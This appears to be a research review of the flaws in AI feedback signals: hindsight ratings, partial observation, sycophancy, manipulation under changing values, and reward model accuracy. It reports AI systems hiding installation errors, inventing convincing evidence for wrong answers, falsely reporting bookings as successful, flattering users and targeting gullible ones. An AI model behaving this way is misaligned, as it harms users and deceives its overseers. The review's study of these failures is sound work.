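If two televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one gives a utility of 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, chose what to buy and picked which of two shops had given better service. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. Under immediate feedback, it compared the shops without seeing how the purchases turned out. Under "partial hindsight", it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the item met the requirement. The researchers call training on these later judgments reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

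Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction in all three settings but lowered true utility, while training on hindsight feedback raised utility. The table gives the results for shopping with a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, as the chatbot. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1. The DPO algorithm trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
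|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed, but the customers' satisfaction was near the top of the scale.

Next, 200 real people tried two finished chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B that had learned from the simulated raters. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement for the item, questioned a chatbot through a menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is based on these returns and is unrelated to the regret of a policy.

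| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either of these chatbots. For the one trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. For the other chatbot, first ratings did correlate with how well participants had done, presumably because people who hear accurate information can predict their own satisfaction.

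The study is less informative about how good hindsight ratings are. The researchers assigned each participant a requirement and then told buyers whether their requirement had been met. The utility measure mainly counts the same thing, so hindsight ratings were bound to follow it fairly closely. The simulated raters' preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, which is reassuring, though ten is a small sample.

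The hindsight-trained chatbots also failed in their own way. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought that one, which met the requirement. The utility was 770 / 950, or 0.81, but the customer had no reason to complain, because hindsight about the purchase would not have revealed the cheaper machine. In another condition, "oracle hindsight", the simulated customer learned everything about all the options, and satisfaction and utility then rose together.

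### Feedback from people who see part of what happened

The dishwasher customer could see the outcome but still lacked the relevant fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general case in which people rate an agent after seeing only part of what it did. People increasingly rate agents this way, because assistants now browse websites and run software while the user sees a summary or a log.

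In their model, a history s of everything that happened has a true return G(s). The person sees only some observations, o, forms beliefs B about which histories could have produced them, and rates the average return under those beliefs:

apparent return of s = sum over possible histories s′ of B(s′ given o) × G(s′)

Standard training on human feedback assumes that the person giving feedback saw everything. It therefore treats the apparent return as the true return and searches for the policy that maximises it.

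Lang and colleagues prove that such a policy, if it is not truly the best, must go wrong in at least one of two recognisable ways. The core of the argument is short. For any policy,

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the policy that is best, but a lower true return. People must therefore either overestimate its return more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which the paper calls "overjustification" when the agent gives up true return to achieve it. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

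In one of the paper's examples of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer. It can skip a difficult package, try to install it normally, or try with a setting that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the package, the user doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or failed and hid the error.

Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 8, a visible failure −6, a hidden failure −8 and skipping 0. A user who sees a silent log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they rate the log at 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8.

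| Action | Apparent return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | −0.8 | 0 |
| Install normally | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−6) = 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 3.6 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−8) = 0 |

Training would favour hiding errors. With these numbers, normal installation looks better only if the user is more than 75% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

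A user's suspicion can also lead an agent to behave in ways the user doesn't want. In another example, successful installations leave no message by default, and a sceptical user assumes that silence means the agent did nothing. So the agent learns to print long logs that the user would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

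A developer could correct for what people can't see by modelling their beliefs. In small simulations, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had not, although the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. But sometimes the feedback lacks the necessary information. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the developer can't learn from any number of comparisons how much the user minds. When the feedback is sufficient, small errors in the model of the person's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, but in practice nobody knows what a user believes about every hidden step of a long task.

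### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real evaluators. They had language models write programs and answer questions about long stories, arguing for each answer. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without knowing which was which. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to pick the correct answer out of two, with the story available. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

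Each question-answering model was trained against one of two reward models. The specific one had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one from users' preferences between chatbots. The programming models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
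|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators didn't put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

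Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on these numbers. They examined the code and describe serious problems with it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can't check whether its answers are correct, so training can only make them sound correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

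Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

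The before-and-after figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. They do show that evaluators can become much worse at their job when a model trains against a judge that can't check the facts, which is the situation the theory of partial observation describes. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in commercial systems, where the feedback came from users instead of paid annotators.

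### Ratings of chatbots in everyday use

The best-known commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

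Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future.

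The episode shows that immediate approval can be a misleading signal in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its own explanation an early assessment. It shows that the company overruled the ratings of users who had liked the model, but not that those users later changed their minds.

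A study of another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, comes closer to comparing early and late judgments by users themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with the potential to disempower the user in one of three ways:

- Distorting beliefs, for example by confirming that the user is the target of a conspiracy.
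- Distorting value judgments, for example by ruling that the user's partner is toxic and that they must leave.
- Distorting actions, for example by scripting every message the user sends to someone they are dating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

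Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average, however, when there were signs that the harm had actually happened and users had acted on the chatbot's judgments or sent its messages. Some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

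This result resembles the drop from immediate to hindsight ratings in the shopping study, but it is partly a product of the method. The classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs, so it tended to select users who were already unhappy. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Hindsight is harder to rely on when users have come to believe something false. These users' approval stayed above average, and most of those who acted on such beliefs, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, said they still believed them and did not express regret. Bad consequences had not corrected their judgment, because they interpreted the consequences through the same false belief. They would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again later.

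A developer doesn't have to pass users' ratings straight into training. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select one. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so the reward model neither favored such replies, as users appeared to, nor selected against them.

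### Asking again later

The direct remedy is to collect a second judgment after the user has acted. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension called BITE that does this. Soon after a chatbot conversation on a subject such as travel, shopping or homework ends, BITE prompts the user to rate it. If an email later arrives on the same subject and shares many of the same words, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the user the original conversation and prompts them to rate it again. The user's browsing history between the two ratings stays on their computer unless they agree to share it.

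Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart, and mostly became less favourable:

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant, at p = 0.045, which is weak evidence for one of five qualities tested. The participants' explanations are more informative. One participant, relying on the chatbot, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it no longer existed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject.

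Not every revision reflected new information about the outcome. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot's habit of agreeing with them. An email on the same subject doesn't prove that the user followed the advice or that it had any effect. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a revised rating reflects better judgment, different expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened. Two weeks is also too short to assess decisions about careers or money, where early and late judgments may differ most.

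### Luck, outcome bias and simulated futures

Even an accurate report of a decision's outcome can mislead someone judging the decision. People tend to think worse of a decision when it turns out badly, even if it was a good one, which psychologists call outcome bias. Assistants trained on hindsight judgments may learn to give advice that usually pleases people but occasionally does them serious harm.

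Suppose an assistant recommends an investment that gains 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 the other time, while keeping the money in cash gives 0. The investment is bad advice because its average return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. But if people see how each choice turned out and pick the better result, the investment wins 90% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score the investment above cash. As with gambles judged by partial return, this happens because the comparisons leave out how much was won or lost.

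Satisfaction ratings have a milder version of the same problem. If people rate the gain 4 out of 5, cash 3 and the loss 1, the investment averages 3.7 and still scores higher than cash. Luck averages out only if the ratings are proportional to what is at stake. The experiments by Liang and colleagues barely test this, because they use yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

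Simulation could help here because a real decision has only one outcome, while a developer can simulate a hundred outcomes of the same advice and show the person all of them, including the ten heavy losses. The person would then judge the gamble instead of one result. This is closer to an informed judgment made in advance than to hindsight, and it is probably the fairer standard for advice about uncertain matters.

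The simulated outcomes may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. They tested this by replacing the large world model with Llama-2-7B, the same small model that served as the chatbot. The smaller model predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility under PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

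This removes one incentive but leaves another, because the assistant can benefit from mistakes in the simulation without influencing it. If the world model wrongly predicts that a useless supplement cures insomnia, an assistant will get high ratings for recommending it, since every simulated customer will sleep well. A small model could do well in the shop because each outcome depended on an entry in a table of features. No such table exists for medical treatments or career changes. Liang and colleagues accept that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

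Hindsight ratings are most trustworthy when the outcome arrives soon, depends little on luck and shows the person what they got wrong. A purchase with a missing feature and a program that crashes both meet these conditions. Advice to leave a partner often meets none of them, and by the time its effects are clear, the person may also have come to want different things.

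## When the person's values change

Suppose Nadia, an accountant, tells her AI assistant on Monday that she wants to move to the tax department. By Friday she no longer does. Perhaps a colleague has told her that people there check the same form all day. In that case she still wants interesting work but has learned that this job is dull. Or perhaps she still thinks tax would be interesting, but after spending the week caring for her sick father, she now wants to be a nurse.

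Either way, an estimate that matched Nadia's judgment on Monday is wrong by Friday. Better information would have prevented the error about the dull job, because she would have changed her mind on Monday if she had heard about the forms. It might not have prevented the error about nursing, because she could have known on Monday exactly how she would feel on Friday and still wanted the tax job. In that case, she made no mistake on either day.

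The two cases can overlap, since a week of caring for somebody also teaches a person what caring is like. Some apparent changes are noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, in a shuffled layout. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same choice changed 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients, while others varied without any clear pattern. An AI should presumably follow considered changes and ignore those caused by tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices isn't enough to distinguish them.

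### A reward function that changes with the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an agent that works for somebody whose values can change. In the standard model, one reward function scores every step. Theirs adds a variable, θ (theta), for the person's cognitive state, which means anything in their mind that affects how they rate things. The model has two main parts:

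- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.
- P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′ and leaves the person in cognitive state θ′.

The agent's actions therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, because existing methods of learning rewards can't separate them. Such a method couldn't distinguish Nadia's discovery about the forms from her new interest in nursing.

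In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates them at +100. The original Bob would want the AI never to show them, while the believer would want it always to show them. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best according to every person someone could become. Knowing all the ratings exactly doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to choose whose ratings count.

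### Four ways to choose whose ratings count

In a two-step example, Nadia's assistant can either leave her evening alone, which she always rates at 0, or talk her into playing online poker. It chooses on Monday and again on Friday. Nadia initially rates a poker evening at −1, but playing once would change her values, and from then on she would rate every poker evening, including past ones, at +3.

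| What the assistant does | Initial self's ratings | Current self's ratings at each step | Final self's ratings | At least as good as no poker by both sets of values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poker | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Poker on Monday only | −1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 3 | No |
| Poker on Friday only | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 3 | No |
| Poker on both days | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | No |

An assistant that maximises the current self's ratings turns Nadia into a poker player, because the 3 she gives on Friday outweighs the −1 she gave on Monday. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

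Maximising the final self's ratings gives the assistant an even stronger incentive to change the person's values. Their objection on Monday no longer counts, because the poker player they become looks back on both evenings with approval. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard training on human feedback, because an answer may already have changed how people judge it by the time they rate it.

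Under the other two objectives, the AI leaves Nadia alone. One uses the values of her initial self, who prefers no poker to any amount of it. The other, which Carroll and colleagues propose, requires every self to agree. It allows only policies that every self the person could become rates at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. From those, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. In this example, only "no poker" qualifies.

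Whether that result seems right depends on the story. Suppose the assistant is instead talking Nadia into volunteering at a hospice, which she expects to dislike but would come to find the best part of her week. Every number in the table could stay the same, so no formula that uses only these ratings can distinguish the hospice from poker. Under the two cautious objectives, she would miss something she might be glad of for the rest of her life. Under the two that made her a gambler, she would become a volunteer. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about Bob's case, noting that other stories with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable.

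The total for the current self also depends on putting Monday's and Friday's ratings on the same scale. If the poker player rated an evening at 0.5 instead of 3, she would still prefer poker to no poker on Friday, but playing on both days would total −0.5, and the assistant would leave Nadia alone. Her choices on each day show which evening she prefers, but not how much Friday's enjoyment should count against Monday's dislike.

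Relying on a person's initial values causes more problems when those values are bad to begin with. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the AI learns his values, the best policy by those values is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to persuade him again if he ever stops believing. Getting new feedback from him may not help, because as long as he believes the theories, he will ask for more of them.

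An AI that serves a person's initial values may still change those values. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. His initial values imply that the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would rate each further day at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the ratings a person would have given at each point if the AI had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growing up but gives the AI no credit for helping someone's values improve further. Another counts only the next step, which would prevent Nadia's first poker evening, since she rates it at −1 at the time. But it would also reward a news feed for serving clickbait, which people click on now but which makes them trust the feed less later. All eight objectives either encourage unwanted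 influence in some situations or are so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

### Past, present and future selves

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask how people should plan their own lives. The poet example comes from Derek Parfit. When he was young, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and this desire didn't depend on his still wanting it later. Once the desire had gone, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Anyone who gives weight to future desires because they think a rational person treats all times in their life alike has to explain why past desires should get none.

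Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what you wanted ten years ago. If he is right, Nadia's assistant should stop considering the tax job as soon as she does, and its estimate of what she endorses only has to reflect her current values.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests the view that only present values count. Bill has always valued facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. On this view, he should apparently call one. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't really changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is profoundly moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* and converts. She has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she lies dying. Her request seems to express her real values. Both approve of calling a priest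 as they die, so an estimate of momentary approval would treat them alike. To tell them apart, an AI would need to know how each came to want a priest.

Pettigrew would instead give weight to past, present and future selves, as in the earlier example about saving for retirement. He uses the example of Blandine to show why a past self's sacrifices should count. She spent years preparing for a life in music, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and began to care most about physics. She now has a university place because of the work her past selves did for the sake of music.

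Pettigrew argues that Blandine may give her past selves' wishes some weight, as a woman might consider the hopes of a dead grandmother who gave up a great deal to educate her. He thinks that some sacrifices even create an obligation. One objection is Robert Nozick's argument that nobody can throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that a benefit can create an obligation even if nobody may enforce it. On his view, an AI would need to combine its estimate of what Blandine endorses today with estimates for her other selves in a weighted sum, and it can't infer the weights directly from her behaviour.

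Some choices change the preferences by which a person will later judge them. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Krister Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't. Predicting their later preference doesn't help them choose, because they will prefer whichever option they didn't take. Bykvist argues that they should compare how they would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how they would feel about a life they weren't leading. Suppose they would rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8 if married, but marriage at 5 and single life at 4 if single. On this view they should marry, because they would rate marriage at 6 while married and single life at 4 while single.

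An estimate that followed this rule would predict how satisfied people will be with the life they end up leading. This is a risky objective for an AI that can change people, because it favours making them easy to satisfy. Nadia's poker evenings score 3 when judged by the values she would have in that life. Bykvist, however, was asking what people should choose for themselves, and letting someone else choose which self to create is a further step.

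Later satisfaction can be a poor guide even without manipulation. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child rather than another. Her later endorsement would be sincere, but it seems a bad reason to conceive now.

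L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that people sometimes can't judge an option in advance. Somebody who has never had a child doesn't know what being a parent would be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about most. Their current rating of parenthood is partly a guess, so an AI's estimate may have no well-founded judgment to match. An AI with data on a million parents might predict that person's later judgment better than they can. Paul objects that people who decide such things from statistics about others give up deciding from their own point of view. She suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

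### Training on users who want different things

Objectives that reward influence don't necessarily produce models that use it, so researchers have run experiments to find out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used about 128,000 starting situations in four settings:

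| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To report success, or to put the user off booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

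The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Background notes contained hints about which users were which, such as signs that a user was gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everybody else suitable advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, this model scored the same as the original.

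The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It often helped more to remove conversations that another model judged harmful. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about tickets and learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments don't show a model changing anyone's lasting values. The conversations were one or two turns long, and the therapy model exploited wishes its users already had. The advice setting comes closest to Nadia's poker evenings. Undecided users who tried the harmful activity had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could raise its ratings by talking them into it. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. More worryingly,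 they found that a model can treat a small group of users badly while the average user sees nothing wrong.

The therapy model had clues about what each user would reward. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has no such clues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge whether they were in the wrong.

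Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had found at fault, and training without validation-seekers left this figure about the same. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised it by three to four points. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong didn't measurably protect at-fault posters. The rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request. When the model could see users' wishes during training, it mostly behaved like the therapy model, siding with nearly all the validation-seekers whether or not they were at fault.

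When a model is trained on everyone's reactions, what it tells one person can depend on what other people want. If some users come to want more reassurance, perhaps after months with an assistant that supplies it, the model may become more reassuring to all users. Evidence for the whole cycle is still missing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which three weeks of repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their offline social lives, but it cautions that existing studies don't establish a complete feedback loop from flattery to manipulation.

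### Which changes are legitimate

An AI can't use Nadia's ratings to distinguish poker from the hospice, so it needs another standard for acceptable influence. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that an AI system should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. One proposal is to judge legitimacy by people's present views about how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such views directly, because its ratings apply to events and not to changes from one set of values to another.

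Judging a change in values by the person's present views often gives a sensible answer. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to value joking a little more. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends time with her. An assistant that encouraged him to do so would be changing his values in a way he already wants. The same standard could separate Nadia's two cases, because on Monday she might well like the idea of becoming someone who enjoys helping the dying and dislike the idea of becoming a gambler.

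But people can also endorse staying as they are. Bob the believer doesn't want anyone to change his mind, and deferring to people's present views would protect his belief as firmly as it protects Giang's wish to lighten up. Carroll and colleagues give a milder example, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. If her first instruction always overrides her later ones, she can never relax the rule, even for a good reason.

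Letting people judge each change by their current values avoids this lock-in but allows drift. Suppose Nadia will always accept one more hour of poker a week than she plays now. After twenty weeks she plays twenty hours a week. She agreed to every increase, but at the start she would have refused anything close to that total. An assistant trained to increase her playing could succeed by suggesting one extra hour at a time.

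It is also unclear why the present view should have this authority. Nadia's ideas about how she should change may have come from her parents or from months of talking to the assistant. If a change in values is legitimate only when an earlier self endorsed it, that self's view needs endorsement from a still earlier self, and so on back to a small child who had no view on the matter. A developer could stop this regress by using Nadia's views from the day before she first used the assistant. That would limit the assistant's influence on the standard, but it would also judge her later changes by the views she happened to hold that day.

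*Constructive Alignment* proposes several limits. One is that people shouldn't regret what happened when they judge it by the values they end up with. Nadia the poker player passes this test because it uses her final values. Other limits apply to conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper commitments, and to how far an AI may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. If playing poker conflicts with commitments Nadia still holds, the limit on conflict could rule it out. But a limit on the size of the shift would treat poker and the hospice alike if they changed her equally.

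A more promising standard judges the change by how it comes about. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities or hides its purpose, and says people can benefit from changing their views for good reasons. If the assistant got Nadia to play by hiding the odds, her later enjoyment wouldn't excuse it. If it told her truthfully what hospice volunteers do and she decided to try it, there would be little to object to. This standard has gaps too. A parent's attachment to a child doesn't come from reasons, yet hardly anyone thinks it illegitimate, and an assistant could greatly change someone's values with true statements that all favour one side.

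Developers can measure influence even while they disagree about which kinds are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues define it as the difference between how a person's ratings change with the AI and how they would have changed if the AI had done nothing. No one can observe both outcomes for the same person, but a developer could give an assistant to some randomly chosen people and not to others, then compare how the two groups' judgments change. If the assistant's estimates matched its users' judgments better every month, the comparison would help show whether the assistant was learning those judgments or changing them to fit its estimates.

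## What an accurate estimate does and does not guarantee

If a person's values don't change and everyone agrees whose verdicts count and under what conditions, a developer can measure how often an AI's estimates match those verdicts. Even if they match most of the time, an agent that searches for the highest estimate may find the rare cases where the estimate is wrong. Estimates that rank everything correctly may also still be a poor signal to train on.

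### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is the share of pairs that an estimate ranks in the same order as the reference judgment. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a reward model r̂, a reference judgment r, and pairs of answers y and y′ to the same prompt:

accuracy = average of 1[sign(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = sign(r(y) − r(y′))]

The bracket equals 1 when the two orderings match and 0 otherwise. If a person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst and a reward model scores them 2, 0.5 and 1, the model gets two of the three pairs right, so its accuracy is 67%. It would still be 67% if the model gave A a score of 200, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

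Accuracy also depends on which pairs of answers are used to measure it. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from a public dataset. It ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model they wanted to train. The lower figure matters more for training, because the reward model then scores only what that language model writes.

RewardBench 2, a widely used test, has 1,865 cases covering factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on topic, and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Outside the ties, each case has one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing scores 25%. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs of answers. Part of that drop comes from the format, because a model that ranked 94%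 of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank the good answer above all three worse ones only 83% of the time (0.94³).

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports a score of 83.8% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open reward model. The model scored 96.3% on safety and 65.3% on precise instructions. Many of these cases have an answer that anyone could check. Results are weaker on preferences that people recorded in ordinary conversations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models on a standard set of such preferences, and none reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

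### How often people agree with each other

Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement between people, which no estimate could remove. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) had language researchers predict which research idea in each of 45 pairs would work better. Individual predictions matched the majority 75.1% of the time, about the same as the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. The 75.1% figure slightly overstates agreement, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

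The researchers agreed with each other more often than they were right. Even when the study used only the best predictor on each topic, chosen after the results were known, accuracy was 60.0%. An estimate that perfectly matched these experts' opinions would repeat their mistakes, and the experts would presumably withdraw many of those opinions after seeing the experiments.

People often treat the rate at which two humans agree as a ceiling for models, but a model can exceed it. Suppose there is a common view on each question and each person reports it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people agree when both report the common view or both depart from it:

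0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A model that always gave the common view would match any one person 80% of the time, well above the human figure of 68%. Scores below 68% are therefore further from the limit than a comparison with the human figure suggests.

Language models' agreement with human raters varies by subject. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested models as safety judges and found overall agreement of 62% to 71%, but on questions about self-harm, agreement was below 60% for every model.

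### Judging safety research

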